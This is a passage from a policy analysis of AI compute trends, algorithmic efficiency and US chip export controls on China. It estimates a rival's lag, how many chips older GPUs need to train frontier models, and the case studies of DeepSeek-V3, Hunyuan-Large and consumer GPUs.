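The two companies measure loss differently, so losses can be compared only within a company. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, scores 15.5 points higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates recent progress at 14 points a year on its own version of the index, so this gap is more than a year of progress. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

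The relationship is also unstable over time. 机器之心 reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, while scores on the capability index had not sped up nearly as much.

Reinforcement learning still needs a lot of compute, because the model has to generate a huge number of attempts and learns little from most of them. But the well-tested scaling laws cover only pretraining, and the size of a training run no longer reliably predicts how good the model will be. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model.

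### How fast the methods improve

Developers can make a model more capable by using more compute or more efficient algorithms (Barnett, 2025). Researchers combine the two as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new algorithm equals one of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old one.

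Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company could measure efficiency gains in its training methods. Suppose the company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then uses the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to work out how much compute they would have needed to match that model's performance. If the answer is 10²⁶ FLOP, the methods have become about three times as efficient in a year.

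Outsiders don't have the companies' scaling curves, so they must work from published models. One approach is to pick a level of capability and track how the least compute used to reach it falls over time. Another is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and release date. Anson Ho and colleagues used the second approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025. Their main estimate was that each year a developer needs only about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

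This estimate is very uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of twofold to fiftyfold, depending on the family of models, and two other methods in the same paper gave about tenfold and twentyfold. Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, acknowledges that in one of his papers he implicitly assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true growth rate might therefore be as much as nine times slower than that paper's estimate, or might be faster. Developers also keep much of their training compute secret, and the public data barely cover reinforcement learning.

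Other evidence still points to training methods improving several-fold a year. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in 2025, with about as much compute as it used for GPT-3 in 2020, yet the newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects. Epoch AI calculates from such comparisons that methods improved two- to fivefold a year. An older estimate, given in Egan (2025), *Global Compute and National Security*, is that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, which is about a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Ho's best guess, allowing for all stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

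Estimates are higher still for catching up with a capability that someone else has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates this gain at 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. A follower has an easier job than the leader because it knows the capability can be reached and can often learn how. A high catch-up rate makes it harder to keep a rival from reaching a particular capability.

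A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to explain by the changes engineers have made. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, which developers now filter heavily and often generate with other models. He also thinks some methods save more compute the larger the run. When developers use such a method in ever larger runs, its growing benefit looks like a series of new inventions.

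### Whether there is a minimum

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train each of most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single training run.

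The disclosed figure of less than 10²⁶ FLOP surprised people. Epoch AI puts the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. The disclosure therefore shows that a developer can build a model near the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but not that the best model needs so little.

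This bar is low. If H100s again run for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 32,500 of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic probably had access to the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025. The run would occupy about 3 percent of those chips for three months. A rival with a tenth of Anthropic's compute could do the same run in the same time with about a third of its chips.

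The compute needed to reach a given capability is also falling. If methods improve sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and less than 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. To keep a rival below that threshold, export controls would have to shrink its total compute just as quickly, not merely slow its growth. The poster backslashN draws a similar conclusion about international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, and fears that smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be enough to train dangerous models.

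AGI might still need far more compute than any model so far, as Amodei assumed in January 2025 when he predicted that it would take millions of chips. Nobody has shown how much it would need. Even if he was right about the first AGI, the same progress in methods would keep reducing the number of chips that later developers need.

### Compute for research

AI companies keep buying many more chips, even though a frontier training run may occupy only a few percent of those they have. Much of the rest serves customers, but developers also need compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which is why Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

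Experiments use so much computing power because small ones can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, as saying that many new ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas fail at small scale but work at larger scale. Training a model to reason at length became very important with later models, but it would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, which was too weak to benefit. A laboratory that can run only small experiments will therefore adopt some bad ideas and discard some good ones.

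Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured this effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Someone testing it only at the smaller size would have missed three-quarters of the benefit. However, every experiment was tiny, using less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the size of the effect at today's scale is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* provides some support from a modern model, DeepSeek-V3, whose most effective innovations were ones that work best at scale.

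Suppose, for illustration, that a proper test of a new idea takes a tenth as much compute as a final training run. A company that tests 50 ideas uses five times as much compute on tests as on the run itself. A rival with a tenth of the compute can test about five ideas, or test more at a smaller scale with less reliable results. Chinese developers are in a similar position. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined.

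Like Anthropic, Egan argues that this advantage is self-reinforcing. That is plausible, but more compute for research gives the leader a lasting advantage only to the extent that it can keep its discoveries secret. A rival doesn't have to repeat the 45 experiments that failed if it can find out about the 5 that worked, and researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to each other. Egan mentions informal conversations at Silicon Valley parties as one way that DeepSeek might have learned OpenAI's methods.

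### How far behind a rival with less compute would be

A simple model turns a compute gap into a time. Suppose a rival has a fixed share *f* of the leader's compute and uses the same methods, and that effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year for both. If the leader has effective compute E today, the rival has *f* × E. After T years the rival has *f* × E × *g*^T. It reaches the leader's present level when that equals E, so *g*^T = 1/*f*, and therefore:

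**T = ln(1/f) / ln(g)**

By one estimate, the United States has about 11 times as much computing power as China, so *f* is 1/11. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve sixfold, *g* is 24. The rival then trails by ln 11 / ln 24 = 2.40 / 3.18 = 0.75 years, or about 9 months. If compute stops growing for both and only the methods improve, *g* is 6 and the lag is about 16 months.

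The fourfold figure is reasonably consistent with the latest data. According to *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year (likely range four to six) since 2020. But Epoch AI has had little information on closed models since early 2025, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that Anthropic's runs are not following that trend. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth, and Epoch AI expects developers to reach the longest worthwhile duration, about nine months, by around 2027.

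A leading company's total compute is the better measure for research and development as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. More recently, Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Because a dollar buys more performance each year, these rates are consistent with compute growing at least fourfold a year.

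The rate at which methods improve makes a bigger difference to the answer:

| Growth in compute per year | Gain from methods per year | *g* | Lag with an 11-fold compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6× | 6 | 16 months |
| 3× | 6× | 18 | 10 months |
| 4× | 2× | 8 | 14 months |
| 4× | 3× | 12 | 12 months |
| 4× | 6× | 24 | 9 months |
| 4× | 10× | 40 | 8 months |
| 4× | 50× | 200 | 5 months |
| 5× | 6× | 30 | 8 months |

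All of these lags are between five months and a year and a half, even though the assumptions vary widely. The actual lag of Chinese models behind American ones has averaged seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The logarithm keeps the calculated lags close together, and it also limits what tighter controls can achieve. With *g* at 24, halving the rival's compute adds only 2.6 months to the lag. Cutting it tenfold, from 1/11 of the leader's to 1/110, would lengthen the lag from 9 months to about 18.

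Faster progress shortens the rival's lag in months but does not bring it closer in capability, because it still has one-eleventh of the leader's effective compute at any value of *g*.

The controls also cause only part of the lag, because China would probably have less compute than the United States even if it could buy any chip. If it had a third as much without the controls, they would account only for the drop from 1/3 to 1/11, which is about 5 of the 9 months when *g* is 24.

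The derivation assumes that both sides grow at the same rate. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level from how long the rival will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are the same when growth is equal. Suppose instead that the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the rival's twofold, while better methods give both a sixfold gain a year. If the leader passed the rival's current level 9 months ago, the rival will need nearly 12 months to reach the leader's.

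**Secret methods.** The formula assumes that both sides have the same algorithms. If the rival's methods are six months behind, and methods improve sixfold a year, its effective compute falls by a further factor of about 2.4, and its lag grows from 9 months to a little over 12. AI companies do have methods worth keeping secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, believes that the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A rival with better methods than the leader's, perhaps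 because scarce compute had forced it to find more efficient ones, would trail by less than the formula predicts.

Companies train models, and a country's compute may be spread over many of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied developers together probably had less than half. If the leading American company has 15 percent of American compute and China puts 40 percent of its own into one laboratory, an 11-fold gap between the countries becomes a fourfold gap between the laboratories, and the lag shrinks to about 5 months. If the American leader instead has 30 percent and the largest Chinese laboratory has 10 percent, the gap is 33-fold and the lag is 13 months. A government that wanted to catch up could therefore recover several months by concentrating its chips, although its other companies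 would have to go without.

**AI that does research.** The formula assumes that methods improve at the same rate for everyone. If AI systems do much of the research, a company with more chips can run more of them and more experiments, so its methods may improve faster than its rival's. Suppose the leader's methods improve twelvefold a year and the rival's sixfold, while compute grows fourfold a year for both. The 11-fold gap in effective compute becomes 22-fold after one year and 44-fold after two. The time the rival needs to reach the leader's current level rises from 9 months to 12 and then to 14.

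There are signs that such an acceleration has begun. AP (2026), citing METR's assessment, reported that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as it did a year earlier. But METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that going further in this direction would lead, "given enough compute", to a system that could design its own successor.

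Researchers disagree about how much compute would be enough. They use a number *r*, defined so that doubling all the research effort so far multiplies the efficiency of AI methods by 2^*r*. If *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and progress could accelerate even with a fixed number of chips. If *r* is below 1, progress slows unless the developer adds chips. Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1.

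Ho thinks estimates of progress from new methods are probably too high, because part of the measured progress came from using the same methods in larger runs, which a developer with a fixed number of chips couldn't do. Davidson agrees that the estimates are too high but expects the error to be small, since companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their runs have grown much. In his invented example, a threefold gain from a year's new methods falls to 2.5-fold when he holds the size of the run constant.

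If Ho is right that chips limit research, controls on chips also slow a rival's discoveries, and the leader's advantage can widen while the compute gap lasts. If *r* is well above 1, even a rival with few chips could set off rapid self-improvement once its models were good enough. The controls would then only delay this, by roughly the 9 months in the example, and the value of the delay would depend on how much the leader could do in that time.

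## Whether older data-centre GPUs are enough to train advanced models

Export controls keep the newest chips from a rival, so they achieve little if older or weaker chips are enough to train advanced models. An A100 from 2020 does the same arithmetic as a B200, only more slowly, and a developer can make up for slow chips by running more of them for longer. With enough A100s or H20s, a developer could probably train a model close to today's frontier. But it would need three to seven times as many chips as with H100s, which would leave it far fewer for running experiments and serving customers.

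### The case for older chips

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argued that controls based on hardware limits are futile because what a chip can do also depends on software, which keeps improving. BIS sets its limits chip by chip, on the assumption that developers need chips above the limit to build leading models. But Nvidia can design a chip just under any limit, as it did with the H20, and Chinese developers can learn to train good models on it. BIS then has to move the limit again.

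The strongest version of the argument that older GPUs are enough applies even if an H20 is much worse than an H100. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, and a limit on each chip's speed doesn't limit how many chips a developer may buy. On this argument, a developer with enough money and patience will still reach that capability, and the limit only makes it more expensive.

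The paper relies mainly on three techniques, the first of which is the mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary ("dense") network uses every weight to process every token. A mixture-of-experts network divides most of its weights among many small sub-networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, has 389 billion weights but uses only 52 billion per token. Training it therefore takes about 13 percent of the arithmetic that a dense model of the same total size would need. The drawback is that the chips must exchange a lot of data, because each token has to be sent to whichever chips hold its experts.

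Developers also save memory and computing time by using shorter numbers, since neural networks tolerate a good deal of rounding. An A100's peak speed rises from 156 trillion operations a second at its 32-bit setting to 624 trillion at 8 bits. Training at 8 bits is difficult because 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range. If one value in a large block is much larger than the rest, the chip has to scale the whole block down to fit it, and the small values round to zero.

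DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek's engineers gave each small group of values its own scale, so that one huge value could spoil only its own group. They also found that the chip kept only about 14 bits of precision in its running totals, so they moved the totals to more precise circuits after every 128 additions. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training.

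Finally, developers can split a model that is too big for one chip across many. During training, each weight typically takes up about 16 bytes, because the chips also store a more precise copy of it, the adjustment to be made to it and some running averages. A model with 389 billion weights therefore needs about 6.2 terabytes, while an H20 holds 96 gigabytes. Software such as Microsoft's DeepSpeed, which Gupta and colleagues found in Tencent's published code, gives each chip a share of this data and fetches the rest when a calculation needs it. About 65 H20s could hold all of it, compared with 78 H100s.

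A cluster large enough to train a large model from scratch in a few months has thousands of chips and far more memory than it needs. Gupta and colleagues call memory the "most significant limiting factor" in training large models and count the H20's extra memory as an advantage, but that is true for a university laboratory with a few dozen GPUs, not for a cluster of this size.

All three techniques also work on newer chips, and some work better there. They reduce the number of chips everyone needs without narrowing the gap between old chips and new ones. The H100 can multiply 8-bit floating-point numbers at twice its 16-bit speed, which the A100 can't do, so moving from 16 to 8 bits widens the H100's advantage over the A100 from about 3 times to about 6. DeepSeek noted that Nvidia's Blackwell chips would support scaling in small groups directly in hardware.

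### Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

The paper's main example is Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent released in November 2024. In Tencent's own tests, it scored 88.4 percent on the multiple-choice test MMLU, against 85.2 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest open model from the American company Meta. Gupta and colleagues reported that Tencent had trained it on H20s and had stated this explicitly in the README file published with the code.

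The evidence for this is weak. In a copy of the README from that month on Ecosyste.ms, Tencent mentions the H20 in its instructions for fine-tuning the finished model, meaning adapting it with a little further training. Tencent had tested this on H20s and found that full fine-tuning needed at least 32. It also says that running the model at 16 bits takes 16 H800s or H20s. Neither passage is about the chips Tencent used for pretraining. Tencent doesn't name those chips in its technical report, the Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hunyuan-Large* (2024), or in *Hunyuan Large*, the description it published with the weights.

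Gupta and colleagues also examined Tencent's training scripts, but Tencent released these for further training of the model, so the settings may differ from those of the original run. They acknowledge that the code alone only narrows the hardware down to a modern Nvidia data-centre GPU. Tencent may well have used H20s, but it could also have used A100s or H800s.

Training Tencent's model on H20s would have been feasible. By the formula in Tencent's report, pretraining took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, about 7,600 H20s or 1,140 H100s could do that in 90 days. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), volume production of the H20 was not due to start until the second quarter of that year, so Tencent would have had to install several thousand chips and finish the run within about half a year.

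Gupta and colleagues also write that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance. Their source is Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. But the same article gives the H20's 16-bit speed as 148 teraFLOP/s, which is only 15 percent of the H100's 989. TweakTown likewise reports that the H100 is 6.68 times as fast by Nvidia's specifications. (In the H100 data sheet, Nvidia prints 1,979 teraFLOP/s with an asterisk. That speed assumes that half the weights are zeros the chip can skip, which is not how developers normally train large models.)

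The mistake makes the H20 look five times as useful for pretraining as it is. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 43,000 H20s if the chip had three-quarters of the H100's speed, but at its actual speed the run takes 217,000.

### How many older chips a large run takes

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a useful test because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute. The table below assumes that every chip achieves 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed. The speeds and power ratings come from Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications* for the H100 and A100, and from Wccftech for the H20.

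| | H100 | A100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed to finish in 90 days | 32,500 | 103,000 | 217,000 |
| Days needed with 32,500 chips | 90 | 285 | 601 |
| Chip-hours | 70 million | 223 million | 469 million |
| Power for the chips, 90-day run | 23 MW | 41 MW | 87 MW |
| Power for the whole data centre | 57 MW | 103 MW | 217 MW |

Training for longer is a poor substitute for having more chips, because a developer facing a very long run may finish sooner by waiting for better methods. A developer with 32,500 H20s would need 601 days of training. If methods improve sixfold a year, it could wait a year and then reach the same capability with a sixth of the compute. That run would take 100 days, so the developer would finish after 465 days.

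The last row of the table assumes that GPUs account for about 40 percent of the power in AI data centres, an Epoch AI estimate cited in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost about $38 million for the run on H20s and $10 million on H100s. A large company can afford the difference. Finding a site with 217 megawatts to spare is probably harder, and dividing the run among several sites means relying on slower links between them.

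The links between chips within a server are fast enough for the H20. It exchanges data as fast as an H100 but does less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second, so it is less likely to sit idle waiting for data. The difficulty is that, at eight chips per server, the H20s would fill about 27,000 servers and the H100s about 4,000, and every server needs network cards, cables and switches.

A larger cluster also has to divide each batch of text, the amount the model processes before its weights change, among more chips. Developers can't keep enlarging the batch to compensate, because beyond a certain size the extra text improves each adjustment very little. Each chip therefore does less work per batch and spends a larger share of its time exchanging results. That makes 40 percent utilization optimistic for 217,000 H20s. At 30 percent, the run would need 290,000.

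Breakdowns also become more frequent. If each chip fails once in six years on average, and each failure stops the whole cluster for five minutes while it reloads its last saved state, a cluster of 32,500 H100s would have a failure about every 97 minutes and lose 5 percent of its time. The 217,000 H20s would have one about every 15 minutes and lose a third of their time. Engineers can reduce the loss by saving progress more often and keeping spare servers ready, but older chips require much more of this work.

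China as a whole probably has enough chips for such a run. Anthropic alone had access to the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025. If the United States had the equivalent of five million in total and China had an eleventh as many, China would have about 450,000, or 14 times what the run needs. It is less certain that any one Chinese developer could gather enough of them in one place.

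### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is better evidence than Hunyuan-Large because DeepSeek described the hardware it used. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as leading American models such as GPT-4o. DeepSeek trained it on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, using 2.788 million chip-hours in total. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $5.576 million.

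Nearly all of that time (2.664 million hours) went on pretraining. Another 119,000 hours went on teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says the cost figure leaves out its earlier research and its experiments with designs, methods and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and is based on renting the chips for only these hours. At an illustrative $30,000 each, buying 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million. DeepSeek also trained V3 on outputs from one of its R1 reasoning models, and its cost table doesn't list the cost of developing that model.

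The $5.6 million figure is a believable cost for DeepSeek-V3's final training run, but it covers only repeating that run once somebody knows exactly what to do. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard scaling formulas to V3 and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 used 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Given the reported hours, each H800 must have averaged about 343 teraFLOP/s, an ordinary 35 percent of its 16-bit peak.

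*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better but took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, about 11 times as many chip-hours as V3. Llama is a dense model that uses all 405 billion weights for every token, also about 11 times as many as V3, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. DeepSeek therefore saved chip-hours by doing less arithmetic, while doing about as much per chip-hour as Meta did.

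DeepSeek-V3 is weak evidence on whether older GPUs are enough to train advanced models, because the H800s it was trained on were hardly old. For AI work, the H800 was an H100 with slower links between chips, and the H100 was still the standard chip for training frontier models in 2024.

DeepSeek's later paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how the company's engineers got around the slow links. They gave every server eight fast network cards. They avoided splitting individual matrix multiplications between chips during training, which would have required constant exchanges over the slow links. They sent each token to experts on at most four servers, and arranged the work so that chips could calculate and exchange data at the same time. They also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks, about 15 percent, for communication.

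This shows that good engineers can overcome slow links, as BIS had effectively conceded in 2023 when it dropped its limit on link speed. They can't overcome slow arithmetic in the same way. V3's pretraining took 54 days. At the same share of peak speed, 2,048 A100s would have needed about 172 days and 2,048 H20s almost exactly a year. The other Chinese models whose makers have disclosed their hardware don't show whether these slower chips are enough either. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), Baidu also used H800s, 2,016 of them, to train ERNIE 4.5.

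### What "enough" means

Whether older chips are enough depends on what the developer wants to build, how much it can spend, how many runs and experiments it needs, and how long it must sustain the work.

Older chips are enough to train a model with capabilities close to today's frontier. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models shows that a developer with methods as good as Anthropic's can stay near the frontier with training runs that 103,000 A100s could finish in three months. This supports Gupta and colleagues more strongly than anything they could cite in 2024, when it was reasonable to expect frontier runs to keep growing several-fold a year and soon become too large for older chips. It is unknown whether the same chips would be enough for AGI.

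Training on older or weaker chips costs several times more. At DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million on H100s. To match that, an A100 would have to rent for 63 cents an hour and an H20 for 30 cents. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared chips by processing performance per dollar at their release prices. On this measure, Nvidia's B300, a faster version of the B200, scores 5.16 times as high as the H20 and 2.57 times as high as the H200. Cost alone won't stop a rival government that thinks AGI will decide the balance of power, because it would readily pay five times as much.

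The number of runs and experiments is a more serious limit. If a developer's experiments take five times as much compute as its final run, and it wants to finish both within 90 days, it needs about 195,000 H100s or 1.3 million H20s. A developer with 300,000 H20s could complete the final run, but it would have only 83,000 chips left for everything else during that time. It would then have to test fewer ideas or turn customers away, so a developer with enough chips to train one advanced model could still have too few to compete.

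Chinese developers evidently feel this limit. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Gupta and colleagues themselves report that Tencent used A100s for one image model, and that a team apparently linked to Tencent used eight H100s for a video-game model. They present this as evidence that Chinese companies can get hold of restricted chips. But if companies go to some trouble to obtain better chips, weaker ones are probably not a full substitute. (Using A100s isn't proof of evasion, since Chinese companies could buy them freely until late 2022.)

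A developer short of chips can avoid some experiments by copying ideas that others have tested. This helps it follow other developers, but is much less useful for reaching AGI first.

How long older chips remain enough depends on whether the developer's target is fixed or rising. The next table shows both cases, starting from the run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. In the first, the developer wants today's capability, and better methods reduce the compute it needs by a factor of six each year. In the second, it has to match a leader whose training runs grow fourfold a year.

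| Chips needed | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100s, for today's capability | 103,000 | 17,000 | 2,900 |
| H20s, for today's capability | 217,000 | 36,000 | 6,000 |
| A100s, to match the leader's runs | 103,000 | 412,000 | 1.6 million |
| H20s, to match the leader's runs | 217,000 | 869,000 | 3.5 million |

Within two years, a few thousand old chips could be enough to reproduce today's most advanced models, while a million would be too few to match the leader's training runs. Both sides in the debate can be right because they have different goals in mind. The argument about AGI involves both goals. Keeping a rival from ever building AGI is like stopping it from reproducing today's models, for which older chips may soon be enough, while keeping it from being first is more like stopping it from matching the leader.

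The second case may overstate the difficulty, since Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some frontier developers are no longer enlarging their training runs as quickly. But newer chips still let the leader do more with the same number of them. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubles every 1.43 years. The B300 has 23.6 times the total processing performance of the H20, but only 3.54 times that of the H200. The rival's disadvantage per chip therefore depends heavily on which older chips it can get.

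### Reinforcement learning and inference

All these chip counts assume that arithmetic speed is the limit, which is true of pretraining. Inference is often limited by memory bandwidth, and the H20 has about 19 percent more of it than the H100.

Which limit applies depends on how many tokens the chip processes at once, for example because it is serving several users. For each batch of tokens, it has to read every weight in use once. At 16 bits a weight takes up two bytes, and each token requires about two operations per weight, so the twos cancel. Reading and calculating take equally long when:

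**tokens processed at once = arithmetic speed (FLOP per second) ÷ memory bandwidth (bytes per second)**

This gives 37 tokens for the H20, 156 for the A100 and 295 for the H100. Below these numbers, the chip's arithmetic units are idle part of the time. An H20 is faster than an H100 as long as each processes no more than about 44 tokens at once. With larger batches the H100 is faster, and from about 295 tokens it is 6.7 times as fast.

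The H20 often compares better with the H100 on modern models than it does in these figures. In V3, each token goes to only 8 of 256 experts in a layer, so an expert processes on average one token in 32. To keep an H100's arithmetic units busy on the experts, a developer would need about 9,400 tokens in progress at once, compared with about 1,200 for an H20. For every new token in a conversation, the chip must also reread the data it has stored about that conversation, which users can't share as they share the weights. Long chains of reasoning add to this data and so make fast memory more valuable. Tencent treats 16 H800s and 16 H20s as interchangeable in its instructions for running Hunyuan-Large, which is consistent with this.

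Reinforcement learning uses inference to generate attempts at each task, then the same kind of arithmetic as pretraining to adjust the weights. A developer could generate the attempts on H20s and adjust the weights on a smaller cluster of H800s. The H20s would need regular copies of the updated weights but wouldn't have to exchange results constantly, so they could be in different buildings.

The Chinese company MiniMax used 512 H800s for three weeks of reinforcement learning on its M1 model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*. The run took about 258,000 chip-hours, less than a tenth of what DeepSeek used for V3, and cost $0.53 million. Doing the same work in the same time would have taken about 430 H20s if memory were the only limit, or about 3,400 if arithmetic were. The actual number depends on how MiniMax divided the work, but a medium-sized company could obtain even 3,400.

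M1 was a small case, and frontier developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning. But the more they rely on it, the less a limit on arithmetic speed will hold back a rival with plenty of H20s. This doesn't apply to the A100, which has only 60 percent of the H100's memory bandwidth and is slower than the H100 at both training and inference. The H20 does well at inference because it is a recent chip with fast memory, and Nvidia deliberately weakened it in only one respect. Its success therefore isn't evidence that older chips in general are good enough.

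### Consumer GPUs

China can also obtain gaming GPUs, which face looser export controls than data-centre chips. According to Gupta and colleagues, Chinese workshops have turned Nvidia's RTX 3090 and 4090 gaming cards into AI processors. Nvidia's driver stops the 4090 from exchanging data directly with other cards, but in June 2024 the startup Tiny Corp. published a modified driver that removes this restriction. The standard 4090 has been above the export limit since 2023, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

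The most detailed estimate of what a stockpile could do is *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It predates the release of GPT-5 in 2025. IAPS simulated a Chinese effort to buy as many high-end gaming cards as possible up to 2035 and found that such an effort could obtain hundreds of thousands, or even millions. Better enforcement would cut the number to about a third.

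Gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. But IAPS estimated that a data-centre GPU would be about three times as fast as a gaming card at training large models in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035. If the 2025 comparison holds for the H100, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take roughly 100,000 gaming cards. The developer would also need to solve problems with drivers, cooling and the cards' shape, which IAPS thought manageable with a large engineering effort.

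IAPS concluded that the stockpile would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much compute as it expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. It would not be enough to keep up with the frontier. The GPT-5 forecast is out of date, because OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so a stockpile could probably train a model as capable as GPT-5 sooner than IAPS expected.

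But IAPS also estimated that the stockpile would provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as the AI chips it expected China to make. If Chinese factories produce chips on that scale, and developers can write good software for them, China will have little reason to train its models on gaming cards.

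## How much computing power the controls keep from Chinese developers

The fourth premise is that export controls greatly reduce China's compute. Nobody has a precise count of the compute Chinese developers can use, but the best estimates suggest that at the end of 2025 they had access to the equivalent of about 3 million H100s, roughly a fifth of what American companies had. About half of the Chinese total came from chips smuggled into China or rented abroad. The controls have therefore held China back less than the written rules suggest, although a new rule and the growth of American supply are now widening the gap between the two countries.

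Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by an H100's, so an H20 counts as 0.15 and a B200 as about 2.5. Because this measure leaves out memory and software, it undervalues the H20, which is good at inference, and overvalues Chinese chips, whose software is less mature.

### A ledger for the end of 2025

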